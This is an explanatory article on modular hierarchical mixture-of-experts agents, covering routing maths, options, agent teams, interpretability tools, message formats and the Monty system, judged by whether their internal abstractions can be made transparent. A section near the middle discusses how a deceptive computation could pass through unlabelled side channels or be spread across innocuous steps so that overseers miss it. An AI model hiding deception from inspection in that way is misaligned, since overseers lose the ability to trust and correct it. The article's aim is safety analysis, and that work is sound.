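# Modular hierarchical mixture-of-experts agents: how they are built and whether their internal abstractions can be made transparent

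## What these systems are and what a claim of transparency means

A modular hierarchical mixture-of-experts agent is an AI system made of specialist parts arranged in levels. At each level, a selecting component picks the specialists that will work on the input, and their results go to other parts of the system. Researchers have built such systems since the early 1990s. Engineers favour the design today mainly because it lets a very large model save computation by leaving most of its parts idle on any one input. Another potential benefit is that a system in separate parts should be easier to understand than one undivided network. This is plausible but easy to overstate, because someone can divide a system into parts without knowing what any of them do.

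A module is a part of a system with a defined input and output and its own program or parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Experts are parallel modules, and the system uses only some of them for a given input. The router, or gate, scores the experts for each input and selects or weights them. A mixture of experts, or MoE, is a model or layer that multiplies each selected expert's output by the router's weight for that expert and adds the results. A dense model uses all its parameters for every input.

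In *Modular Deep Learning*, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) group experts with the reusable behaviours of acting agents and with adapters, which are small trainable add-ons to a finished model. They describe all three by the same choices: what the modules are, how a routing function selects among them, how the system combines their outputs, and how training proceeds. They define modularity as a correspondence between strongly interconnected components and the functions those components perform. An engineer can specify the components directly, but the correspondence has to come from a person who assigns each module its function or from training, and ordinary training does not reliably produce it. Clusters of neurons do form in plain networks, but Csordás and colleagues, whose 2021 experiments the survey reviews, found that a network tends not to reuse a given sub-network for similar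 sub-tasks.

### The standard MoE layer

MoE layers are most familiar from transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this vector. One part of a layer moves information between tokens, and another part, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately. An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network with many parallel experts and a router.

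He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, write the layer out in its usual form. The router first gives each expert i a score for the token vector x, in the simplest case a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant:

sᵢ = βᵢ · x + αᵢ

A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Top-K selection then keeps the K experts with the highest scores, sets the rest to zero and rescales the survivors so that their weights gᵢ again add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum

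y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

over the selected experts, where Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes. Take four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With K = 2 the router keeps the first pair, and rescaling lifts their weights to 0.73 and 0.27.

Some models do not rescale the weights. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) multiply each selected expert's output by its raw softmax value, so the same pair would get 0.64 and 0.24. Their models use only one expert per token. Rescaling would make that expert's weight 1 whatever the scores were, so the router would get no training signal through that weight. Anyone reading a router's log needs to know whether the weights were rescaled.

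The log is also incomplete. Some designs add shared experts, which process every token without going through the router. In the Switch design, each expert accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, equal to an even share of the tokens multiplied by a "capacity factor". With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a factor of 1.25, the limit is 160. No expert processes the tokens beyond that limit, which go straight to the next layer. Fedus and colleagues report that this typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

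Left to itself, a router may send almost everything to a few favourites, the failure known as module collapse. The usual remedy is load balancing, an extra term in the training loss that spreads inputs evenly over the experts. The version in *Switch Transformers* is

loss = α · N · Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives to expert i over the batch. With four experts and perfectly even routing, the part after α comes to 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert draws 70% of the tokens and of the probability while the others draw 10% each, it rises to 2.08, and with total collapse it reaches 4. Only P carries a gradient, since counting tokens is not a smooth operation. The coefficient α has to be large enough to balance the load and small enough not to drown the main objective;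 after trying values from 0.1 down to 0.00001, Fedus and colleagues settled on 0.01.

That formula doesn't take into account what the tokens mean. A router that assigned tokens to experts in rotation, regardless of their content, would satisfy it perfectly. Even use of the experts in an MoE model is therefore evidence that the balancing term worked, but little evidence about whether the experts have distinct jobs.

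Recent models divide their work very finely. Routing sparsity is the number of active experts divided by the number available, so a smaller ratio means sparser routing. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) examines three open models: gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32 experts (a ratio of 0.125), gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of 128 (0.031), and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B uses 10 of 512 (0.020). The researchers ran each model on 100 prompts from each of ten categories, including chat, code and mathematics, generated 256 tokens per prompt and recorded the active experts at every position and layer. In all three models, the active set changed at nearly every token (an average switch rate close to 1). This makes it hard to picture a "mathematics expert" that stays active throughout a proof.

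A theorem that He and colleagues prove for statistical purposes gives a more basic reason for caution about reading a mixture expert by expert. If every expert outputs one fixed number, whatever the input, then a fixed average of the experts is also a fixed number. But if a router chooses among them for each input, the mixture can approximate any continuous function within the experts' range as closely as one likes, given enough experts, even when only K of them are active at a time. For functions of one variable between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1, the best single number can miss by 0.5, while ten experts with one active at a time miss by at most 0.05. The number of experts this guarantee requires grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and dividing each axis into ten in a ten-dimensional space takes ten billion. In such a system, the boundaries set by the router determine how the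 output varies with the input, so a complete and correct description of every expert could explain almost nothing about the system's behaviour.

### Gates above gates

A mixture of experts is hierarchical when one router, or gate, sits above others. In *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, Jordan and Jacobs (1993; later work usually cites the 1994 journal version) arranged the parts as a tree, with experts at the leaves and gates at the branching points. Every gate and every expert receives the same input x. Outputs pass up the tree from the experts, and each gate blends the outputs below it. If gᵢ is the top gate's weight for branch i, and gⱼ|ᵢ is the weight that branch's gate gives to its j-th expert, that expert's share of the final output is gᵢ × gⱼ|ᵢ.

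Suppose the top gate gives a weight of 0.7 to the left branch and 0.3 to the right. The left gate splits its share 0.9 to 0.1 between experts A and B, and the right gate splits its share 0.2 to 0.8 between C and D. To show how the gates blend the experts' outputs, let A, B, C and D output 10, 20, 30 and 40.

| Expert | Top gate | Lower gate | Leaf weight | Expert's output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
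| A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 10 | 6.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 20 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 30 | 1.8 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 40 | 9.6 |

The leaf weights add up to 1 and the system outputs 19.1. Expert A has by far the largest weight, but D supplies half of the result because D's output is larger. A statement such as "the system relied mainly on A" is therefore true only if it refers to the weights rather than to each expert's share of the sum.

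The weights are also forecasts, because a gate computes them from the input alone, before the correct answer is known. Jordan and Jacobs call them prior probabilities, in contrast to the posterior probabilities that training computes once the target is known. If the correct answer fits D's prediction five times as well as it fits any other expert's, Bayes' rule raises D's share of the credit from 0.24 to 0.61 and the right branch's total from 0.30 to 0.64. Training then shifts the top gate towards the right branch for inputs like this one. The scores for the present input therefore explain why an expert got the work, and the training history explains the scores, but a trace of one run contains only the scores.

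In the original tree, every expert contributes to every output. Following only one branch at each level saves computation, but it can miss the leaf with the largest weight because the top gate's choice is made before the lower gates' weights are considered. Suppose the top gate gives 0.55 to the left branch and 0.45 to the right, and the lower gates split (0.5, 0.5) on the left and (0.9, 0.1) on the right. The heaviest leaf is on the right, at 0.405. A system that commits at the top goes left and reaches a leaf with a weight of 0.275, and inspecting only the chosen path doesn't reveal that a heavier leaf was available.

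### Skills, teams and the three scales

The routers described so far choose afresh for every input. An agent that acts in the world often needs to commit to a course of action and see it through. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) a unit for this, the option. An option, also called a skill, has three components:

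- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Their example is an option for opening a door. The agent can start it only where there is a door. Under the option's policy, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open. If β were 0.1 in every state, the option would last ten steps on average. A manager, which they call a policy over options, picks one of the available options, waits for it to end and picks again. A single action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so a manager can mix longer options with single actions.

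Earlier theory treated such extended actions as indivisible units. Sutton and colleagues stress that options are "no longer black boxes", because each one is an ordinary policy that a researcher can, in principle, examine and change. But if π is a large neural network, a researcher may know what the option is for without understanding how the network chooses actions. Tracing behaviour also requires knowing which option is running, because the agent's action depends on both the current state and that option, so the same state can lead to different actions. The agent will look erratic to an observer who records only states and actions.

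The third scale is a team, in which one language-model agent receives a task, divides it up and directs other agents, which may direct others in turn. *Giving AIs safe motivations* uses the name "open agency" for a related hope, roughly that of building more transparent agents from machine-learning components that remain black boxes. In a team, the agents are opaque but their messages are in plain language, whereas inside a network the messages are vectors that no one can read unaided.

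| Scale | Module | What selects it | How long a choice lasts | What the module passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network | Expert sub-network | Router in the layer | One token at one layer | A vector, added to the residual stream |
| An agent | Option (skill) | Manager policy | Until the stopping condition | A changed situation, and control |
| A team | Language-model agent | Directing agent | One delegated task | Text, files, results of tools |

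Conclusions about one row don't automatically apply to another, though the shared diagram makes it easy to assume they do. For example, a readable hand-over between two agents is not evidence about the experts in a layer, and tracing which experts process each token does not show which skill an agent is using.

### What is inside a module

An abstraction is a representation that drops detail and keeps what a later computation or decision needs. For example, an agent might reduce the pixels of an image to "there is a door here." A system's abstractions are transparent if people can find them inside the system and check what they do. Knowing which module ran only narrows the search. Researchers then look for features in the module's activations, which are the numbers it produces as it works. Features are directions or units that each stand for one property of the input.

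A unit that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and a unit that responds to several unrelated ones is polysemantic. Polysemantic units are common. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them share directions. For example, three features can be represented in a plane as arrows of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the others. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so the three features interfere. When one is present, a reading along either of the others gives −0.5 instead of 0. If the features seldom occur together, the network can tolerate these errors, but a person who inspects one coordinate at a time will see several features mixed together.

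A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this. It is a second, separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Training pushes it to rebuild the original vector accurately and charges it for every feature it switches on. In the usual form it minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fₖ

where x is the activation, x̂ the rebuilt version, fₖ ≥ 0 the strength of feature k, and λ the price of using features. A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to read one property off the activations. *The Story So Far* illustrates the idea with a network of three neurons: a researcher gets the network to process cats in many contexts and averages the activations. Subtract the average for contexts without cats, and the difference is a direction that the researcher can look for in new activations.

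*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), reports that SAEs approximate the activations with some reconstruction error, and that probes find correlations without showing that the model uses what they detect. For example, a vector can contain the information that a text is in French even if the next computation does not use it. Dividing a network into experts does not remove these problems. According to the survey, sparse structure does not guarantee clear meaning, since features inside it can stay polysemantic.

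### Readable parts on the path of computation

SAEs and probes are post-hoc methods, which explain a finished model with added tools. In intrinsic interpretability, the builder instead makes the model's own working parts readable. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two by causal necessity. A method is intrinsic if its readable components lie "on the critical computation path", so that modifying them directly changes the output. An SAE trained separately is not intrinsic, because deleting it leaves the model unchanged.

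The criterion is a good starting point, but a model can meet it even when only a small part of its computation is readable. It is more useful to ask how much of the computation runs through the readable part. Suppose a model assesses patients using a named concept, c, for the presence of fever, and its builder adds a second, unlabelled pathway, z, to recover lost accuracy. If the output is 0.2c + 0.8z, with both quantities on the same range, then changing c changes the output, so c is on the path, but z contributes up to four fifths of the result. Hybrid designs of this kind are called concept bottleneck models with side channels. Gao and colleagues still class them as intrinsic, but note that they sacrifice part of the match between explanation and computation to gain capability.

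An MoE model automatically meets the half of the criterion that requires its experts to be on the path, since their outputs enter the sum. This doesn't make the experts readable, and the survey notes that builders typically optimise routing for load balancing rather than "semantic transparency". Transformers also have a built-in bypass, the residual stream, which carries each token's vector past the experts as well as through them, so later layers can use information that no expert in a given layer processed.

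### A proposal for architectures that are readable from the start

One response is to design for readability throughout. *An Investigation of the Frameworks of “Positive Attractors” and “Inherently Interpretable Architectures”* (Kralisch, Eris and colleagues, 2023) comes from work on this at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams research questions about AI risk. According to its *AISC 2023 progress report for March* (2023), the project aimed to study neurosymbolic systems, which join neural networks to explicit symbols and rules, as a more interpretable paradigm than current deep learning.

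Under the proposal, specific functions would belong to specific modules, so that an observer could trace an output back to the region that computed it. The computation would also have a structure that people could read directly, such as a graph, without an intelligent translator. Researchers would begin with a small system that they definitely understand, enlarge it a little, and predict what it will learn and how quickly, given its training environment, objective and training time. They would then run the experiment and, if the prediction failed, go back to the theory before enlarging the system again. The steps would get smaller as the system approached human ability.

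The team wants understanding, not only knowledge, and illustrates the difference with an example from philosophy. A father tells his son that faulty wiring burned the house down. The son now knows the cause, but he doesn't understand how wiring could start a fire, so he couldn't say which other houses are in danger. Someone reading a router's log is in the same position. The entry "Expert 17 handled this token" may be true and may even name a cause, but it doesn't help the reader predict what the system will do with the next input.

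The boldest claim in the team's proposal is that if a graph is the basic structure of the computation, an attempt to deceive would also have to be in the graph, where people could see it. When a method instead relies on the model, or on a second AI, to report what the model is thinking, the report can be deceptive.

That conclusion is premature, partly because it requires the graph to carry everything that influences the output. The team concedes that a human-readable format may lack the flexibility or precision needed for high performance, and builders of concept bottlenecks have already added unlabelled side channels to improve performance. A deceptive computation could run through such a channel without appearing in the graph.

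The labels would also have to be correct. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that causal diagrams of the kind Judea Pearl made famous are no more interpretable than neural networks. In his well-known example, the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the sidewalk and make it slippery. The diagram looks very readable, but without the words on its five nodes, only a handful of arrows and some probabilities remain. A textbook author chooses what each node represents, but when a system learns its own nodes, a researcher has to work out what each one tracks, and can get it wrong. A node labelled "what the user wants" might actually track what the user will approve of. The two differ when the user makes a mistake, which is when the distinction matters. The post's title probably claims too much, since a person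 can test fifty discrete nodes one at a time far more easily than a million tangled weights. But this advantage is one of degree, and it depends on actually doing the tests.

Finally, evidence of deception can be present in a readable graph without anyone recognizing it. Auditors can miss fraud in a company's accounts because each entry looks ordinary on its own, and a large enough graph could likewise spread a misleading plan across a thousand innocuous steps. The deception argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. If the readable structure carries all of the relevant computation, and tests have confirmed what its parts stand for, then the structure contains evidence of deception that a capable search could find. That is a reason to build such systems, but people would still need to examine one before trusting it.

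The rule about predicting before enlarging holds up better, because others can see when a prediction is wrong. It is weakest at the last step, when a system of a given power first operates in a domain. Daniel Filan's *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* rejects starting with simple systems and scaling them up slowly as a substitute for analysis before deployment. Even if a system's power has grown gradually, the problems it causes may increase suddenly. Good predictions about smaller systems are weaker evidence about a system that is different in kind than about one that is only the next size up.

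### Modules assembled and modules discovered

Filan's post argues for mechanistic transparency, which means understanding a system's internal structure well enough to predict how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. He hopes that training can favour transparent networks with little loss of performance, and he was researching how to make networks modular and identify their modules. The discussion under the post contains the clearest objection to transparency through modularity, which uses a laptop as its example.

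One side pointed out that people understand laptops, so complexity alone cannot rule out understanding. The critic replied that the comparison covered two different plans. In the first, developers would build small networks that each do one thing, understand those, and use them to build bigger modules, repeating the process at each level. They would then understand the final system as a manufacturer understands its laptops. In the second, developers would train a large network end to end with a penalty that favours modular structure, then try to make sense of the resulting modules. That would be more like trying to understand a laptop found before anyone had made one.

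The objection seems right, and each plan has a drawback. The critic thought that assembling a system from understood parts would make it much less competitive, because developers must make the modules one at a time and forgo end-to-end training. Discovering the modules after training keeps the performance, but people must still do the work of interpretation. For an image classifier of the time, the critic estimated that training cost about $50 and that interpretation would take about ten person-years at $250,000 each, or 50,000 times as much. The estimate dates from around 2020 and was a back-of-the-envelope figure, so the ratio deserves little weight today. The critic's reasoning about how the effort grows has held up better. In the best case, with clean modules, the effort of understanding a network grows in proportion to its size. It grows faster if people cannot easily identify the modules,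 even where they exist. Another participant quoted a bleaker guess by Wei Dai, that the outcome would be "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", with too many modules and interactions for any human team to understand.

They also disagreed about errors. The critic held that all abstractions leak, so a stack of them can hide a problem at every level. Filan replied that once researchers have a model of a module under which all would be well, they can train the module to fit that model more closely, and that with luck the remaining errors will be independent of each other and reduce performance rather than cause a catastrophe. The critic wondered whether one could then run the model in place of the module, but guessed that this would work badly because good abstractions without leaks may not exist. Researchers could test this guess by replacing the module with the model and measuring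 how much performance the system loses.

The exchange ends with a possible compromise, which is to train a moderately capable system end to end, study its modules, and use them in training a more capable one.

Standard MoE models are partly designed and partly learned. An engineer decides how many experts there are, where each begins and ends, and how they connect, but training determines what each expert does, so that has to be discovered afterward. Hand-written options are largely designed, while the contents of learned options largely have to be discovered. In a team of language-model agents, a person or a directing agent assigns the roles in words, but someone still has to check whether each agent's work matches its role.

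### Five questions for a claim of transparency

Anyone who claims that a modular system is transparent should be able to answer these questions for particular inputs, not just in general.

1. Which module ran, and why? A router's log answers the first part if it also covers shared experts and skipped tokens. The second part needs the features of the input that raised the score, and preferably some account of how training came to reward them.

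2. What did the module compute? A label such as "grammar expert" is a hypothesis about this. So is a list of the inputs on which the module is most active, which describes when the module works and leaves open what it does.

3. What did it pass on? The message may be a vector, a changed situation or a paragraph of text. What counts is the part of it that the next module uses, along with anything that reached the next module by another route.

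4. Where does the system reuse the same abstraction? He and colleagues argue that without shared experts, routed experts have to learn common structure over and over. If five experts each hold their own version of "this clause is negated", an explanation or a repair that covers one of them leaves four untouched.

5. Does changing the module have the predicted effect? In the tree above, switch off expert A. If its share simply disappears, the output falls from 19.1 to 12.8. If the lower gate hands A's share to B, the output rises to 25.4. An explanation that does not commit to one of these numbers beforehand cannot be wrong, and so it has not yet explained anything.

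## Choosing the levels and the messages that pass between them

Before training starts, a builder can partly settle what a module passes on by deciding what each level of the system represents and what form its messages take. In a household robot, the lower level might represent the angles of the joints, and the upper level might represent only which objects are in which rooms. The upper level's order to the lower one could be a list of 500 numbers, a code, a symbol such as FETCH(cup) or an English sentence. Anyone who later tries to follow the robot's behaviour will have to work with these choices.

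In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) sets three requirements for a good abstraction. It should still allow near-optimal behaviour, an agent should be able to construct it efficiently, and it should shorten planning or learning. An abstraction can meet all three and still mean nothing to a human reader. A builder who wants legible levels therefore has to make legibility a separate requirement, which may reduce performance.

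### Message formats in one game

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHA*, compared several message formats in the video game Minecraft, where an agent sees the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse. Their hierarchical agents choose what to do in two steps:

A ~ π₁(· | obs, ins)

a ~ π₂(· | obs, A)

Here obs is the current screen image, ins is the player's instruction, and ~ means "drawn from". First, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) receives the image and the instruction and writes an abstracted action A. A smaller network then receives the image and A and picks the primitive action a, made up of key presses and mouse movements. The large model has to run only once per message because the small one can act on the same message for many steps.

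The formats differ in what A looks like. A language skill names a whole goal, such as "chop down trees". A motion names a movement but no object, such as "Go forward, Turn left". A grounding action joins a verb to a position on the screen, as in `Mine(object='oak_log', position=[100, 200])`. Because the message includes the position, the lower network can mine whatever is there without learning what every named object looks like. A latent action is one of 15,000 code tokens with no meaning fixed in advance. A separate network learns these codes by compressing stretches of recorded play into tokens from which it can rebuild the original actions.

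These formats cover three of the four main kinds of message. The fourth is the continuous vector, which experts inside a transformer pass on. The two levels of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network built for puzzles, also exchange continuous vectors.

| Kind of message | What it can carry | Where its vocabulary comes from | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous vector | Many properties at once, in fine gradations | Training adjusts sender and receiver together | Nothing directly; probes and SAEs recover part of it |
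| Discrete code | One entry from a fixed list | A network compresses recorded behaviour | When each code occurs; its meaning only by collecting examples |
| Symbol | Whatever its fields allow | A designer, or an algorithm that works from the agent's skills | Its literal content, if the labels are correct |
| Plain language | Almost anything, often vaguely | A language model already has it | All of the wording, but not how the receiver will take it |

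The messages differ greatly in capacity. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each could in principle carry 65,536 bits, while one latent token carries at most log₂ 15,000, or about 13.9 bits. A grounding action has eight possible types (3 bits), and if its position can be any pixel of the 360-by-640 screen, the position adds at most 17.8 bits. If 400 pixels lie on the log, the choice among them could carry 8.6 bits that someone who reads the message as "mine the log" would miss. Modules trained together would have an opportunity to develop a private code that uses these bits, but Wang and colleagues trained the upper and lower networks separately, so theirs did not.

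The team tested the agents on more than 800 hand-checked tasks in game worlds the agents had not seen before. The tasks fell into three groups: moving and gathering in the open world, crafting through on-screen menus, and combat. The table gives average success rates. Its last row is for a flat agent, which writes key presses and mouse movements with no message in between.

| Message | Open world | Menus | Combat |
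|---|---|---|---|
| Language skill | 11.3% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Motion | 27.4% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Grounding action | 37.1% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| Latent code | 24.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| No message | 27.0% | 25.8% | 10.0% |

Grounding actions performed best of the message types in every group and are far easier to read than latent codes, so legibility need not reduce performance. But plain-language skills, the easiest to read, performed worst in the open world. The average rankings also reversed on some individual tasks. The motion agent killed the sheep almost every time, and the skill agent succeeded at chopping down trees in 95% of runs. The message format also limits what the whole system can do. "Turn left" can't be used to specify a slot in a crafting menu, and the motion agent never completed a menu task.

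Each format came with its own lower network from earlier work, so a low score may reflect a weak network rather than a bad format. That is less likely to explain the result for menus, where the flat agent did nearly four times as well as the best agent with a message. The final model, which learned several formats at once and issues keyboard and mouse commands itself, reached 32.5% on menus and 31.9% on combat. A builder who cares only about scores would have some reason to remove the boundary between levels, which would also remove the messages a person could inspect.

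The original recordings contained only images and key presses. Wang and colleagues later wrote a rule-based program that added the readable labels for abstracted actions. "Approach the sheep" in the training data is therefore the program's description of what a human player did, and the player may have had something else in mind.

### Orders in the form of rewards

An upper level can send the lower level ratings of how desirable various outcomes are, instead of a skill or a target. The lower level then computes how to reach them. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016) built a stack of levels this way in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process, the standard model of a decision problem in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards.

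In the linearly solvable kind, there is no list of actions. The agent starts from passive dynamics P, the probabilities with which it would drift from state to state if it did nothing, and replaces them with probabilities a of its own choosing. Its reward in state s is

R(s) − λ · KL(a ‖ P)

where the KL divergence measures how far a departs from P, and λ sets the price of departing. Solving the problem gives every state a desirability z, which is high where good rewards are within cheap reach. The best policy multiplies each passive probability by the desirability of the state it leads to, then rescales:

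a(s′ | s) = P(s′ | s) z(s′) / Σ P(s″ | s) z(s″)

Desirabilities add, so an agent can combine its solutions to old tasks into the best policy for a new one, provided that the tasks differ only in their final rewards. Suppose an agent stands between two doors and would drift to either with probability 0.5. It has already solved "reach the left door" and "reach the right door". If a new task gives these weights of 3 and 1, the doors have desirabilities of 3 and 1, and the agent goes left with probability 0.75. In an ordinary decision process, the two solutions wouldn't directly give the best policy for a task that rewards both doors, because choosing the single best action is not a linear operation.

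Saxe and colleagues stack such problems as follows:

1. The designer marks some states of the lower level as subtask states, for example one or two points in each room of a building. These are the only states of the upper level.
2. The upper level gets its passive dynamics from the lower one, as the probability that an agent drifting from one subtask state next arrives at another.
3. The upper level solves its own, smaller problem. It then sends down a reward for each subtask state, proportional to the difference between the probability it has chosen and the passive one.
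4. The lower level approximates those rewards by a blend of tasks it has already learned, and acts on the blend.
5. When the agent enters a subtask state, this tells the upper level that the lower one needs new guidance. The upper level updates its own state, which takes no time in the world, and sends new rewards.

Suppose the two doors are subtask states, and the upper level would drift to each with probability 0.5 but plans to reach the left one with probability 0.9. The differences are +0.4 for the left door and −0.4 for the right. If the constant of proportionality and λ are both 1, the desirabilities are e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 and e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67, and the agent goes left with probability 0.69. Someone who inspected only the upper level's plan would expect 0.9. To predict behaviour from the message, a reader also needs the constant of proportionality, which converts the plan into rewards.

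Each number in the message belongs to a known place, so a person can draw the whole message on a map, but it doesn't reduce to one subgoal. When Saxe and colleagues ran the system in a grid of four rooms, several subtasks had non-zero weights at every moment. If two rooms were equally far from the goal, the upper level put rewards in both. With options, exactly one skill runs at a time, so an observer can identify it, but describing a blend of tasks takes a list of weights.

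The benefit of this hierarchy depends on how many tasks the agent must learn. For a ring of N positions, learning to reach every position takes on the order of N² computation steps without a hierarchy and N log N with one. With 1,024 positions and a subtask every ten positions, that is about 12,500 steps instead of about a million, ignoring constant factors. For a single destination, a flat system needs only about N steps, and the advantage disappears. The four-room demonstration is weaker evidence than this analysis. The upper level had solved its problem before the lower one began to learn, so the faster learning does not account for the work of building the hierarchy. The designer also chose the subtask states by hand.

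### Symbols built from skills

Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, removes that choice by deriving the upper level's states from the agent's skills. A symbol in his scheme is the name of a test that any lower-level state either passes or fails, so it stands for the set of states that pass. Every skill supplies two such sets: its initiation set, as with any option, and its effect set, which contains the states in which it can end. One skill can safely follow another if

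effect set of the earlier skill ⊆ initiation set of the later skill

because then the agent can start the later skill wherever the earlier one leaves it. Konidaris and two co-authors had shown in 2014 that symbols for where skills start, together with those needed to work out where they end, are both necessary and sufficient for planning with the skills. In the simplest case, where a skill's end state doesn't depend on where it began, n skills yield 2n symbols.

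In this loop, the agent alternates between acquiring skills and building symbols from them. This gives a new, smaller decision problem, in which the agent looks for skills and repeats the process.

Konidaris illustrates this with a taxi on a grid of 25 squares, four of which are depots. There are 25 × 25 combinations of positions when the passenger is outside the taxi and 25 more when the passenger is inside, which makes 650 states in all.

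At the first level, the skills are driving to each depot, picking up and putting down. Suppose the passenger is at the blue depot and the taxi at the red one. Driving to blue puts the taxi and the passenger on the same square, as picking up requires. The agent can then drive to red and put the passenger down. As long as journeys begin and end at depots, only 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 states matter.

At the second level, that chain becomes one skill, "passenger to red". It can start whenever the passenger is at another depot, and it ends with both the taxi and the passenger at red and the passenger outside the taxi. With one such skill per depot, the initiation and effect sets distinguish only where the passenger is, which leaves four states.

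To answer a request, the planner looks for the highest level whose states can represent both the start and the goal. Konidaris timed it on three requests, all starting with the passenger at the blue depot. For comparison, he also timed a planner that had the same skills but worked with all 650 states, and another that could only move the taxi one square at a time, pick up the passenger and put the passenger down.

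| Request | Level that could answer | Hierarchy | Skills only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger to red | Second | under 1 ms | 770 ms | 1,423 ms |
| Passenger to red, taxi to yellow | First | 11 ms | 1,011 ms | 1,767 ms |
| Passenger to a square with no depot | Base | 1,343 ms | 1,174 ms | 1,315 ms |

Most of the gain in the first two rows comes from the smaller set of states, since skills alone cut planning time by less than half. The last row shows what happens when an abstraction lacks something the task needs. Every upper-level state places the passenger at a depot, so the planner spends time searching two levels in vain before falling back on the original problem. Konidaris designed the taxi's skills by hand, so the experiment tests the symbols, not the discovery of skills.

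A label such as "passenger at blue" has an exact definition that anyone can check by expanding it level by level into the set of base states it covers, which isn't possible with a diagram whose nodes have only names. However, Konidaris notes that the planner can discard the tests once it has worked out which skills can follow which, so the builder would need to keep them for an auditor. For a robot with cameras, the tests would also usually be learned classifiers, which can be wrong.

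The symbols also contain only what the skills require. In another of Konidaris's examples, a robot moves an apple between two boxes. Its first set of symbols includes whether the gripper surrounds the apple, but the top level has only "apple in box 1" and "apple in box 2", so it can't be used to answer questions about the gripper. If the robot later acquires a new skill, the set of symbols has to change, and anyone who learned to read the old set must learn the new one.

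### Monty: one format for every part

The designs so far use different content for orders and reports. Monty, an open-source system from the Thousand Brains Project, a research group in California, uses one format throughout. The name honours the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed that the mammalian cortex repeats one basic circuit, the cortical column. Monty has sensor modules that process raw input, learning modules that build models of objects, and a motor system that moves the sensors. The Thousand Brains Project's *Cortical Messaging Protocol* defines a valid message as features at a pose. The pose gives a location and a rotation in three dimensions, relative to the body or another common reference point. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, write a sensor's message at time t as

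φₜ = {xₜ, Rₜ, nₜ}

where x is the location, R is the orientation of the patch of surface and n holds everything else, such as colour and the amount of curvature. For a patch of a mug, the message might amount to "30 centimetres ahead, facing left, red, strongly curved".

A learning module stores each object as a set of such points in the object's own coordinates. To recognise an object, it keeps many hypotheses, each with an object, a rotation, a location on the object and an evidence score. When the sensor moves, the module shifts the location in each hypothesis to match and compares the new observation with what it has stored there. A wrong surface orientation lowers the score, but colour can only raise it, because the designers wanted shape to count for more. The module stops when one hypothesis outscores the rest by a set margin.

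A module can also send a goal to the motor system. Suppose its two leading hypotheses are a mug and a soup can. The module lays one stored model over the other and finds the point on the mug farthest from the can, which will be on the handle. It then sends the pose from which the sensor would see that point. If several modules send goals, the motor system follows the one with the highest confidence. A person can read both the goal and the two hypotheses that produced it.

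Learning modules at the same level exchange votes about one object. Before sending a vote, a module adjusts each hypothesised location for the distance between its own sensor and the receiver's. If one fingertip seems to be on the rim of a mug and another is five centimetres below it, the first module's vote supports "mug" for the second only at the corresponding place on the mug's side. Two modules that detect mug-like features in an impossible arrangement therefore do not strengthen each other's hypotheses.

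Hierarchical connections concern two different objects, a part and a whole. *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) describes them within the theory of the brain on which Monty is based, using the example of a cup with a logo. The lower region recognises the logo and sends up its identity, which the upper region treats as a feature at one location on the cup. This message doesn't include the lower region's model of the logo, so someone reading it sees only a pointer to a model that stays in the module that sent it. The upper region, in turn, predicts which object the lower one should be observing and at which point on it. The two directions differ because the logo could equally be on a hat, whereas a known cup with a logo determines what should be at each location.

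Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in simulation on 77 household objects, after training it on each one in 14 orientations. A sensor covered only a small patch of the object at a time.

| Condition | Correct object | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
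| The same, with every surface bright blue | 73.1% | 7° |

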